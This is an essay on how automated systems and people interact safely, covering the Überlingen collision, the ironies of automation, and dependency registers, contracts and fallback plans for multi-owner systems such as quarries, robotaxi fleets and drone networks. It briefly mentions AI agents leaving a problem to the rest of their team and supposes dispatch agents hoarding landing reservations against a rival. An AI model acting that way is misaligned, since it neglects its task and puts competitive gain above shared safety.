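The Swiss air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for this part of German airspace. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest at about 11:15, a habit management had tolerated for years. Technicians were rearranging the centre's control sectors that night. Their work put the radar into a reduced mode without its visual collision alert and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The remaining controller did not know the alert was off. He had refused to give up the telephones when a technician first asked,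 but agreed a few minutes later when a departing system manager assured him they would be back in about 15 minutes.

A delayed Airbus then approached Friedrichshafen, a nearby airport. The controller had to guide it from a second workstation on a different radio frequency, and he lost time trying to reach the airport on a backup phone system that did not work. Meanwhile, the Boeing and the Tupolev were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, received an automatic alert about two minutes before the collision, and staff there tried to phone Zurich eleven times. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller first.

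The last 50 seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev | Zurich controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic | |
| 43 | | | Begins an order to the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend". The captain starts down about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb". The crew is already starting to descend | |
| 33 | | A copilot points out that TCAS says climb. The pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
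| 29 | | The crew acknowledges the repeated order | Repeats the order, then says the other aircraft is on the right, when it is on the left |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" | | Does not hear the report, because the Airbus is calling on the other frequency |
| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot repeats it, but the descent continues | |
| 0 | Collision | Collision | |

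BFU concludes that the controller's order came about a minute too late to keep the prescribed distance, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The two TCAS instructions would also have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, so both descended.

TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under certain conditions. One was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The aircraft descended so evenly that they never met this condition.

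The Tupolev crew had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute when the controller told them to descend. His order seemed to settle the matter, and he then repeated it. The crew did not consider that TCAS was very probably telling the Boeing to descend as well. The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned his attention to the Airbus.

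Almost every role in the table lacked something that night. The controller had the authority to separate the aircraft, and the BFU thinks he could easily have done so with an earlier warning. The technicians did not know how busy he had become. A manager sat nearby to support him, but nobody had told the controller this, and he took the manager for another technician. Several people could have offered help but assumed it was not their job, much like the AI agents that left a problem to the rest of their team.

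An earlier incident had also shown the hazard of leaving one controller alone. In May 2001 the same controller had let two aircraft come too close while working a sector alone. The company added a distance scale to the radar screens but still let controllers work alone at night. On the night of the collision the scale was unavailable too.

### The rule that was missing

There was no clear rule, binding on all crews, about which instruction to follow when TCAS and a controller disagreed. ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter after the accident that its 1997 pilot-training objectives already said to follow TCAS. But the main operating procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority. The Tupolev's manual prohibited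 manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction, but elsewhere described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

The gap had already appeared 17 months before the Überlingen collision. On 31 January 2001, two large aircraft nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and people on board were injured, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). Japan's investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

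In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. ICAO also set out to study whether aircraft could report advisories to controllers automatically. An existing rule barred controllers from interfering once a pilot had reported an advisory, but in this case the pilot reported the advisory 23 seconds after it was issued, and the controller never heard the report.

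The rule works when crews obey it. DHMI, Turkey's airports authority, describes a later incident in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb and TCAS told it to descend. Both crews followed TCAS, and their aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

However, crews often do not obey it. *Follow the TCAS RA* (2021), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, studied a year of radar data and found that crews followed only 38 per cent of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction in 34 per cent. A second analysis with looser criteria still found that 45 per cent of responses were incorrect. The exact shares are uncertain because radar recordings are imprecise, and the recordings do not show how often a controller's instruction was the reason. Even so,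 nearly two decades after ICAO settled which instruction takes priority, many pilots still responded wrongly in the few seconds they had.

### The ironies of automation

The Zurich controller had to notice for himself what an automatic alert would normally have shown him. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this kind of difficulty two decades earlier in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a paper on people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but designers' own errors can also be a major source of trouble. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not automate. Bainbridge calls these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", with little thought given to supporting the person who does them.

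People are left mostly to monitor and take over, and automation makes both harder. Skills fade without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has only watched for years may now be inexperienced. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual actions. An operator who takes over "may set the process into oscillation" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018), as the two charging programs did to their power line.

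Bainbridge supported separate steps of the argument with existing research from industrial plants and laboratories. Studies of process operators had found that experienced operators move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. Vigilance experiments had found that even motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Later evidence from cars agrees with this research. Thieme and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which drivers took 2 to 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car in non-urgent situations. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 60 to 780 metres in that time.

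In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict her path, and it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. A car travelling at 70 kilometres an hour covers about four metres in that time. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Her inattention contributed to the death, but the design relied on a person staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

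It therefore helps to consider how long the operator can be away, as a ship classification described by Thieme and colleagues does. If a ship can calculate how long it can manage alone, the operator may leave and rely on it to alert them in time. Otherwise, the operator has to judge when it is safe to leave. This suits ships, which usually have a long time to act. A car about to hit something may leave only a second, and no person on standby can be ready that fast after a long period of inactivity.

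### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people near an automated system can take the blame for its failures even though they had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the people who absorb the blame protect the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

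Her evidence comes from well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on her work, names the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of an Air France jet and the Uber safety driver. The Air France autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

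A few famous cases can't establish how often people are blamed for outcomes they had limited control over. The amount of control also varies. The Uber driver, for example, was supposed to watch the road and could have looked up.

The Überlingen collision gives mixed support to the idea that blame falls on the people closest to an accident. BFU stated that its purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. It listed the controller's lateness and the Tupolev crew's decision as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and the night staffing as systemic ones. The headline of Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* mentioned only the people closest to the accident, although the article also blamed Skyguide, the controller's employer. By then the controller was dead, killed in 2004 by a man who had lost his family in the crash. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew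 of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide.

Misplaced blame harms safety mainly by leaving the hazard in place. If Skyguide had done nothing but replace the controller, the next controller would still have worked alone at night, and the next crew would still have read the same contradictory manuals.

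### Analysing the exchanges between people and machines

Designers can look for such problems before an accident. In December 2025 three engineers at the British firm Synoptix published a method for doing so. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, orient, decide and act, possibly at very different speeds. The analysis has five steps:

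1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and in what order.
2. Mark every point where one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite the failures in terms of the actual job.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list comes from looking at each exchange in more than one way. One is to compare how people use the machine's output with what the designer intended, since they may misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. Another is to check how accurate the output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether it varies when the input is the same, whether a small change in input alters it greatly, how it expresses uncertainty, and how the machine performs at the edge of the conditions it was built for.

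In the paper's invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller after an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land. The controller may not be able to understand the recommendation in time. As a result, the controller may learn to ignore the AI, or may follow it without understanding. The cause could be unusual data or a recommendation that keeps changing. Remedies include training controllers in how far to trust the AI and monitoring how often they accept its advice.

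Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the second, third and fourth steps and offer no fixed procedure for tracing. They have not tested the method on a real system or compared it with another. The Überlingen accident suggests that marking exchanges may not reveal every hazard. An analyst could mark each crew's exchanges with TCAS and with the controller, but TCAS sent nothing to the controller, and that missing link was part of the hazard. The analyst would have to notice in the final step that two sources could give one crew opposite orders. A diagram of one person and one machine would also not show what happens when many machines need the same person.

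### When a thousand cars ask for help

In an invented example, a company operates 1,000 driverless cars and employs 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request for help. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car sends one request every two hours, or 500 an hour in total. That keeps about four staff busy, so 20 seems more than enough.

Then something unusual happens across the city, and each car needs help after every 6 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 10,000 requests an hour. The staff can still answer only 2,400, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars still driving send 2,400 an hour. Each car gets one answer every 25 minutes, of which it spends 6 minutes driving, 18.5 waiting and half a minute being helped. At any moment, 240 cars are driving and 760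 are standing still.

| Driving time between requests | Staff busy | Time from one request to the next | Cars driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 4 | 120.5 minutes | 996 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 60.5 minutes | 992 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 30.5 minutes | 984 |
| 12 minutes | 20 | 25 minutes | 480 |
| 6 minutes | 20 | 25 minutes | 240 |

Requests can become four times as frequent with hardly any effect on the fleet. Once cars ask more often than about every 25 minutes, the effect grows quickly. If they suddenly began asking every six minutes, nearly half the fleet would be standing still six minutes later, so a supervisor who waited to see whether the queue would clear would act too late.

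The calculation uses averages and leaves out much that would make matters worse. Requests arrive in bunches, and stopped cars block others, which then need help too. If confusion raised the time per request to 45 seconds, only 160 cars would be driving. Smith suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also says a car might reject every suggestion its remote helper can make. The San Francisco blackout produced this kind of queue of requests for help.

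Hiring enough staff to avoid a queue would be expensive, since the company would need at least 77. Sending 740 cars to the kerb is cheaper. Twenty staff can support the remaining 260 at the higher rate of requests, and 240 of those would be driving at any moment, the same number as with the full fleet. Keeping the other 740 in service would obstruct the streets without moving more passengers.

### Human adaptation or automatic limits

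*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the habit of treating variation in human performance as a weakness to eliminate or control. It calls this variability an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. Designers cannot foresee everything, so somebody has to adapt when the design no longer fits the situation.

Überlingen partly supports this. The staff in Karlsruhe recognised a danger in airspace they did not control and kept trying to warn Zurich. Only a dead telephone line and a rule stopped them from intervening. The Zurich controller also adapted when the telephones failed, by asking the Airbus crew to contact Friedrichshafen themselves. But working around the failed telephones took his attention from the two aircraft he most needed to watch. Improvising can also hide from people and their managers how close a system is to failing.

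The opposite response is to treat human approval as a bottleneck and replace it with automatic limits. Thieme and colleagues list as an open question whether people are a good backup for automation. For TCAS, BFU comes close to saying they are not. It accepts that pilots have the final say, but points out that they have no better basis for a decision than the device does. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can now fly the avoidance manoeuvre itself.

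Human approval is a weak safeguard for software agents too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents make 10,000 small payments a day. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 83 hours, so the company would have to hire about ten reviewers or accept a quick glance at each payment. Even a careful reviewer who saw one payment at a time could miss that the total had exceeded a company-wide cap, which a running total would catch.

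Automatic limits are therefore well justified when someone can state the limit in advance and the danger develops in seconds, or when there are too many decisions for people to examine. But a limit covers only what its designer thought of, and two automatic safeguards can work against each other as easily as TCAS and a controller did. During the AWS outage, engineers had to switch off a safeguard that was removing healthy equipment. A program would have needed instructions for that particular situation, but the engineers could work out what was happening and had the authority and time to act.

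Approving single actions is probably the worst use of people, because it gives them a small decision, little information and hardly any time. In the example of the 1,000 cars, one supervisor who can withdraw 740 of them is more useful than several extra people answering requests. A program could order the withdrawal faster, when the queue reaches a set length, but a supervisor might know that residents are using the cars to escape a fire, in which case withdrawing them would be wrong. A sensible compromise is to have the program begin the withdrawal by default and let the supervisor stop it.

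Such a supervisor needs practice and spare time, and both cost money even when nothing goes wrong. On the ordinary day in the example, 16 of the 20 staff are idle. A company could dismiss half of them with no visible effect until the next emergency. If it keeps them, Bainbridge's argument implies that they will need regular drills, because they will not learn to manage a queue of several hundred cars on ordinary days.

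## What a systems-of-systems approach would require

A supervisor can withdraw one company's cars from the streets, but not the rival's cars blocking the same junction. Preventing failures between systems with different owners requires technical measures that cover all of those systems. The accidents and experiments so far suggest seven such measures, and engineers have at least a partial method for each. The *SUCCESS Final Technical Report* (SUCCESS Project Team, 2020) describes the closest thing to a trial of all seven, which took place at Volvo's automated quarry, largely in a simulator.

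### One boundary and one list of losses

The wheel loader's wrong GPS position looks harmless to anyone who analyses the loader alone, so the owners have to agree on what the whole includes and which losses they all want to avoid. Baumgart and colleagues developed a process for this called SafeSoS. It has three levels, and at each one the team describes both the structure (what is there) and the behaviour (what it does):

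- The macro level covers the whole site. The team lists the machines, the people who could get hurt, including visitors and rescue crews, and conditions such as ice, which lengthens braking distances. It describes the site's states, such as morning start-up, normal work, evening shutdown and recovery from an emergency stop. It also draws up a list of losses, ranked by how critical they are.
- The meso level covers the connections. The team records which machines communicate, whether they do so directly or through a server, and how the state of one depends on the state of another.
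- The micro level covers a single machine, but only the details that matter to the others, such as how the emergency stop works inside a hauler.

The team then applies guide words at every level, because the same word points to different hazards at each one. "Late" can mean that nobody notices an intruder in time at the macro level, or that a position report is delayed at the meso level. "More" can mean that more machines are working than at the start of the day. Baumgart and colleagues added "incorrect" for a message that arrives on time and has the right length but contains the wrong route.

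The process has found at least one serious hazard at the design stage. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, compared two designs for handing a hauler from fleet control to a remote operator. In one, the operator asks fleet control to release the hauler. In the other, the operator sends the request to the hauler, which then checks itself out of the fleet. Each controller's emergency button works only on haulers connected to that controller. In both designs, the hauler could leave fleet control before the remote control had connected to it, and at worst nobody could then stop it.

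*A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, later combined the process with five analysis methods, including fault trees and HAZOP. *Controlling interactions with other systems*, by Javed, Muram and Punnekkat, offers it as guidance for other industries. Its weakness outside a quarry is that somebody has to bring all the owners together, and they have to be willing to talk.

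They also have to use the same terms, losses and severity scale. In the handover study, the team rated severity from 1 to 10 and gave a danger to people a 9 and a halt in production a 6. The car standard ISO 26262 has four severity classes, all for harm to people, so it can't be used to rate a halt in production. For a hospital waiting for blood, a halted delivery could be as bad as a collision. If each owner sends in ratings on its own scale, the combined list will put hazards in the wrong order. Owners can keep their own scales internally if they convert the ratings they share to a common one.

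Axelsson wants the common framework to extend beyond safety, because safety, security and privacy risks affect one another. For example, a login that keeps intruders away from the remote control also delays an operator who needs it urgently.

### A dependency register

In San Francisco, a utility, a city and a robotaxi company each knew part of the chain of dependencies. A dependency register would put that knowledge in one place. Each entry needs enough detail for both sides of the dependency to act on it. The example below uses the quarry, with invented figures.

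| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who depends on what | Haulers depend on the position that the wheel loader reports |
| Kind of dependency | Cyber |
| What the haulers need | A position correct to within 2 metres and less than 1 second old |
| Sign of trouble | No report for 1 second, or a sudden jump |
| What the haulers do then | Stop before the loading area |
| How long they can manage without it | Until they reach the loading area |
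| Who answers for it | A named person at the loader's owner and one at the haulers' owner |
| Last check | Date, and the software versions on both sides |

A large register needs some way of ranking its entries. Paul Garvey and Ariel Pinto introduced one in 2009, called functional dependency network analysis. It rates how well each system is working from 0 to 100 and describes each dependency with two numbers. The strength, α, is the share of the receiver's performance that comes from the provider. The criticality, β, is how far above the provider's level the receiver can stay. If the provider is at level P, the receiver's level is the smaller of

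αP + 100(1 − α) and P + β.

Suppose that the haulers depend on the loader's position with α = 0.3 and β = 20, and on the radio network with α = 0.6 and β = 40. Losing the position reports completely would reduce the haulers to 20, while losing the network would reduce them only to 40, even though the network dependency is twice as strong. The haulers' initial decline also gives little early warning when the position reports degrade. As the reports drop from 100 to 50, the haulers fall only to 70, but as the reports drop from 50 to 0, the haulers lose another 50 points.

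These scores depend on expert judgement and measure lost performance rather than danger. A hauler that receives no position stops and gets a low score, while one that receives a wrong position keeps working at full speed and gets a perfect score, even though it may hit the loader. The ranking therefore helps identify what would halt the site, but the register also has to cover what happens when the information is false.

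### Interface contracts checked during operation

When two cautious cars wait for each other at a junction, each maker has assumed, probably without writing it down, that the other driver will eventually move. An interface contract, which pairs each system's assumptions with its guarantees, would expose that assumption.

Contracts between vehicles can look circular. Car A guarantees that it will stay in its own space if car B does, and car B guarantees the same about car A. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) avoids this circularity by proving safety one step at a time. A coordinating program assigns each vehicle a free space. If all the vehicles are in their own spaces now, and each can stay there for one more step, then none of them collide during that step, and the same reasoning applies to the next. The proof requires a single coordinator for all the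 vehicles, and rival fleets do not share one.

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, work without a coordinator. A ConSert lists several guarantees a system can give, each with its own conditions. Experts or an authorised body check it by hand before the system goes into use, as *WAP* (2021) explains. During operation, the systems themselves work out which conditions currently hold.

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) presents ConSerts for a platoon of two trucks, possibly from different makers. The leader guarantees that its reported speed is accurate to within 2 km/h. If its wheel-speed sensing fails, it estimates its speed from the engine and guarantees accuracy only to within 4 km/h. The follower also needs messages to arrive within 300 milliseconds, and if they don't,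 the trucks stop platooning.

A calculation shows what these guarantees are worth. The follower must be able to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as it can. Leaving out a small allowance for a follower that is accelerating, the safe distance is

d = vρ + v²/2b − u²/2c,

where v is the follower's speed, ρ its reaction time, b its braking, u the lowest speed the leader could really have, and c the hardest the leader could brake. Suppose both trucks appear to be driving at 80 km/h, the follower reacts in 0.5 seconds, and each truck can brake at 6 m/s². Without messages, the follower has to rely on its radar, which here has an error of up to 5 km/h and cannot measure how hard the leader is able to brake. It then assumes 12 m/s², the worst case that Mair and Althoff (2023), in *Provably-Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, use for an unknown vehicle.

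| What the follower receives | Leader's lowest possible speed | Leader's hardest possible braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed to within 2 km/h, and braking limit | 78 km/h | 6 m/s² | 13 m |
| Speed to within 4 km/h, and braking limit | 76 km/h | 6 m/s² | 15 m |
| Nothing | 75 km/h | 12 m/s² | 34 m |

When the guarantee weakens from 2 to 4 km/h, the follower can slow by 2 km/h and open the extra gap in about four seconds. If the messages stop, the follower needs another 21 metres of gap, which takes about 15 seconds to open at 5 km/h below the leader's speed. Until the gap has opened, the follower is closer than its new safe distance, so a certificate that simply switches to a lower level can leave the trucks at risk of a collision just after the switch.

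Mair and Althoff's protocol deals with part of this problem. Before a vehicle can raise its braking limit, every vehicle coupled behind it must confirm that it is following from far enough away. Until then, the vehicle in front keeps its old limit, even if messages are late or lost. Mair and Althoff proved that such a change never makes a safe platoon unsafe, and they tested the protocol in simulation. The drawback is that a lead truck limited to gentle braking must stay further from whatever is ahead.

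Conditional certificates have not spread far. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the opening of an online handbook for practitioners, says that scientific publications have so far been the main way to learn about them. The certificates require an industry-wide agreement on what a term like "speed error" means, and conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false. A program can check whether a message is 300 milliseconds old, but it cannot reliably check whether a language-model agent's message is misleading.

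### Limits on interaction

Some limits work even when nobody knows what the other systems will do. The simplest is to allow fewer systems in the same place at once. At the quarry, a hauler that arrives too fast at a crowded loading point may not be able to stop in time, even with a collision-avoidance system. The SUCCESS Project Team therefore let only one hauler at a time into the loading point. The server holds the next hauler in a queue until the loaded one has left, then admits it at no more than 20 km/h.

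A rate limit does the same for messages. The simulated server that collapsed under repeated requests could handle 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. If the limit capped repeats at a tenth of original requests, the total would be at most 33 and the backlog would clear. But if ordinary demand grew to 33, the total would be just over 36 and the backlog would grow again, so somebody has to revise the limit as clients join.

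Damping makes each reaction smaller or spreads reactions out over time. Besides dividing up the total gain on their power line, the charging companies could have each charger wait a random time before restarting after a power cut. If 1,000 chargers each wait a random time of up to ten minutes, about 100 restart per minute instead of all at once.

A circuit breaker cuts off an interaction when a measured value passes a threshold. For example, a purchasing agent might stop sending orders to a supplier after five failures in a row, then try a single order a minute later. This prevents a flood of repeated orders, but it also cuts off the supply, which may be more dangerous than the flood if the orders are for medicine.

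Using different models limits how many agents fail together. Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance per month of a fault that stops every car running it. A fleet with one model has a 1 per cent chance of losing all its cars. If the fleet is split evenly between two models that share half their faults, the chance of losing all the cars falls to 0.5 per cent, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 1.5 per cent. Variety therefore helps when half the fleet can keep an essential service going, but it increases the risk when losing half the cars is enough to block the streets.

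### Coordinated fallback

A driverless car that can no longer drive safely moves to a fallback state called a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and test procedures for the two simplest ways of reaching it, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this idea assumes that less motion means less risk. The assumption is usually true of one car on a quiet street, but it is false for a car on a railway crossing, and for a hundred cars that stop on the only road to a hospital, even though each has followed its rule correctly.

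In *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021) consider what happens when many cars reach the limit of their abilities in one area, for example before roadworks. Each car asks its driver to take over and stops if the driver doesn't respond. The risk grows when several cars do this together. In their scheme, roadside equipment sends each car a different suggested place to hand over control and a location where it could stop safely. Spreading 30 handovers over 3 kilometres instead of 300 metres, for example, would increase the average spacing from 10 metres to 100 metres.

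A group of vehicles also has more options than a single vehicle when something goes wrong. In a 2023 paper on minimal risk manoeuvres for cooperative and collaborative vehicles, Vu and colleagues distinguish a local minimal risk condition, in which a faulty vehicle stops and the rest continue working, from a global one, in which the whole group stops. The quarry uses the local kind when its movable crusher jams or people are in the crusher's loading area. The site stops loading haulers there and continues with the wheel loader alone.

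The main weakness of coordinated fallback is that it may depend on the component that has failed. For example, a car whose radio is down cannot receive roadside advice. Each vehicle therefore needs a stored plan that it can carry out alone, such as a map of streets where it must not stop. The owners also need a sequence for restarting vehicles, since a fleet that restarts all at once can cause a new jam. Leaving the fallback state is hard, and *Automated vehicles* (2026) is devoted to this problem.

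### Monitoring the whole, and analysing changes

A fleet operator can monitor each car closely and still miss the state of the fleet as a whole. In the example of 1,000 cars, an alarm on the number of busy remote staff would sound much earlier than an alarm on the number of stopped cars. In systems with several owners, often nobody collects the equivalent measures, such as the total load on a power line or the free space at a junction.

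The SUCCESS Project Team used Volvo's training simulators as a "digital twin", a working model of the site. The team compared operating data from the twin with the safety contracts and, where they differed, updated the contracts and the safety argument to match. This keeps the documents close to reality, but it needs a safeguard against loosening a contract to fit unsafe behaviour. If haulers regularly pass closer to one another than the contract allows, the team can either make them keep their distance or change the figure in the contract. Both would make the documents match reality, but only making the haulers keep their distance would protect anyone.

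Every change to a constituent system should also prompt a reassessment of the whole system of systems. The SUCCESS Project Team reports that after a reconfiguration of the quarry, analysts using STPA would have to revise the whole control diagram and search for unsafe commands again, which would take "huge efforts". Owners who update their agents every few weeks will not repeat this analysis after each update.

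Contract theory offers a way to decide which changes need a full analysis. As *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning Under Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) explains, a new contract refines an old one if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. If a software update lets the following truck tolerate a message delay of 400 milliseconds instead of 300, and its guarantees stay the same, the leader's owner has nothing to reconsider. An update that needs the leader's speed to within 1 km/h does not refine the old contract, so the two owners have to talk before anyone installs it.

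This test covers only what the contract includes. An update that makes robotaxis request help twice as often would pass if the contract set no limit on requests. A sensible rule would be to use the test for small changes, run the simulator for any change that alters how often systems interact, and repeat the whole analysis at fixed intervals.

### A safety case for the whole

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Reich and colleagues point out that the distance between two trucks depends on both trucks, so neither maker can argue alone that the distance will stay safe.

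A safety case for the whole has to support four claims:

1. The common list contains the losses that matter to the people affected.
2. Each constituent system keeps its contract. The evidence comes from its owner's own safety case.
3. The contracts and interaction limits together prevent the known hazards.
4. If an assumption fails, somebody or something will notice, and the systems can reach a suitable fallback state in time.

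Reich and colleagues package the parts as "digital dependability identities", machine-readable files that can be combined and that contain a system's claims, the evidence for them and its demands on other systems. The version a truck carries on the road leaves out the design details and holds only what the trucks need to check each other's guarantees. This partly meets the objection that companies will not share their designs, although a rival still has to trust whoever checked the evidence. In the two-truck example, the follower is ultimately responsible for safety because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state when the radio link is down.

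A safety case can also make people believe a system is safer than it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that its safety case had left many hazards open or unclassified, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The Nimrod was a single aircraft with one operator. When a system has several owners, each owner can easily assume that someone else's document covers a gap, so the combined case should list the claims that nobody has yet supported.

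### A test on a drone delivery network

A city with two competing drone companies is a harder test of these requirements than the quarry, which has one operator. Suppose each company has up to 30 delivery drones in the air. If a storm approaches or the radio network fails, each drone flies to the nearest of five landing fields with eight places each. Either company can show that its 30 drones fit into the 40 places. But a storm would force both fleets to land at the same time, which could leave 20 drones circling with little battery power left.

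The shared boundary and the dependency register would reveal this quickly, because both companies would enter the same 40 places as their fallback. The companies could then agree on a contract that no drone takes off until it has reserved a place within its battery range. The safety argument works one step at a time, like the one for the cars. If every drone in the air has a reserved place, and each drone reserves one before taking off, every drone will still have a place after the next take-off. The rule limits the two fleets to a combined 40 drones in the air at once, a third fewer than before.

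The drones also need time to land. If each field can take one drone every 30 seconds, eight drones need four minutes to fill it, and every drone's battery reserve must cover that time. Each drone should store the location of its reserved place before take-off in case it loses the network. Monitoring has to include the fields. If the city closes one for a festival, eight drones may lose their places, so the owners must move those reservations before it closes. If one company switches to a larger drone that fills two places, its own flights are unaffected, but the change breaks the contract if the contract covers size.

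The example also includes risks that the list would miss. An ambulance helicopter might need a landing field at short notice, and its operator has signed no contract. The companies could keep one field empty for it, which would lower the limit to 32 drones. If AI agents dispatch the drones and each aims to make as many deliveries as possible, an agent also has a reason to reserve places early to keep them from its rival. The reservations would need an expiry time and a cap for each company.

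### Incomplete registers and new interactions

One valid objection is that nobody can write a complete register. Rae and Alexander's observation about lists of hazards presumably applies to dependencies too, since no method is sure to find them all. A long register may even do harm if people treat it as complete.

But an incomplete register can still prevent accidents, and it could have covered most of the dependencies in San Francisco. The other measures rely on the register to different degrees. A limit on how many cars may stand still in one district would have applied in both the blackout and the jam of 4 July, because it doesn't depend on why the cars stopped. Limits and fallback plans that apply whatever the cause are the best protection against dependencies missing from the register.

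The other objection, as Perrow argued, is that every safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest of the system. For example, in January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days. Both times, prices reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the scheme and acknowledged that some investors had hurried to sell before the next halt.

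The quarry's safeguards could also conflict. The SUCCESS Project Team uses virtual fences to keep haulers out of dangerous areas and orders nearby haulers to drive away when a machine fails. A hauler whose only way out crosses another fence could not obey both rules.

This objection is a reason to choose safeguards carefully. Some safeguards, such as a longer gap between trucks, an empty landing field or a single hauler at the loading point, give the systems fewer ways to affect one another, and their main drawback is lost capacity. Others, such as circuit breakers, moving fences and automatic withdrawals, monitor other systems and react to them, which adds new connections. Owners should enter these reactive safeguards in the dependency register like any other system, and test them both individually and together. Where either type would work, the one that removes interactions is usually safer,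 but a company under pressure to make more deliveries will also be more tempted to give it up.

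## Who can act when no one controls the whole

Suppose the two drone companies agree to keep one landing field empty for the ambulance helicopter, but one later starts using it at busy times. Its drones are in no danger, but the field may be full when the helicopter needs to land. This hazard needs an owner who can make the company stop. But the companies are part of a system of systems because each runs its own business, and the more power a hazard owner has over them, the less independent they are.

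*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three easily confused ideas. Responsibility is a duty to ensure that people take or avoid certain actions to reduce risk. Accountability means having to justify actions and decisions. Authority is the power to give orders, make decisions and enforce them. The paper expects a person who is accountable for a risk to have authority over it, and considers people morally responsible only if they control the action and understand its likely consequences. During the San Francisco blackout, the city's dispatchers had the knowledge but Waymo had the control, so for a time perhaps nobody met both conditions.

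The study, commissioned by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, also divides the control of complex systems into three layers. Governance consists of laws, standards and incentives, through which governments express how much risk society will accept. Management coordinates design, operation and maintenance, often across several companies. The task and technical layer covers the engineering and the work of operators and users, including people who take part unwillingly or without knowing it. In the case of the helicopter's field, the reservation software could reject the booking, the companies could agree how to share the lost capacity, or the city could allow flights only if the field is kept empty. The companies can change their software and agreements whenever the field becomes valuable enough, so only the city's rule is likely to last.

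McDermid and colleagues call their framework a first iteration, and in its present form it is more useful for description than for analysis. It can help identify which layer lacks an owner, but not who should own it.

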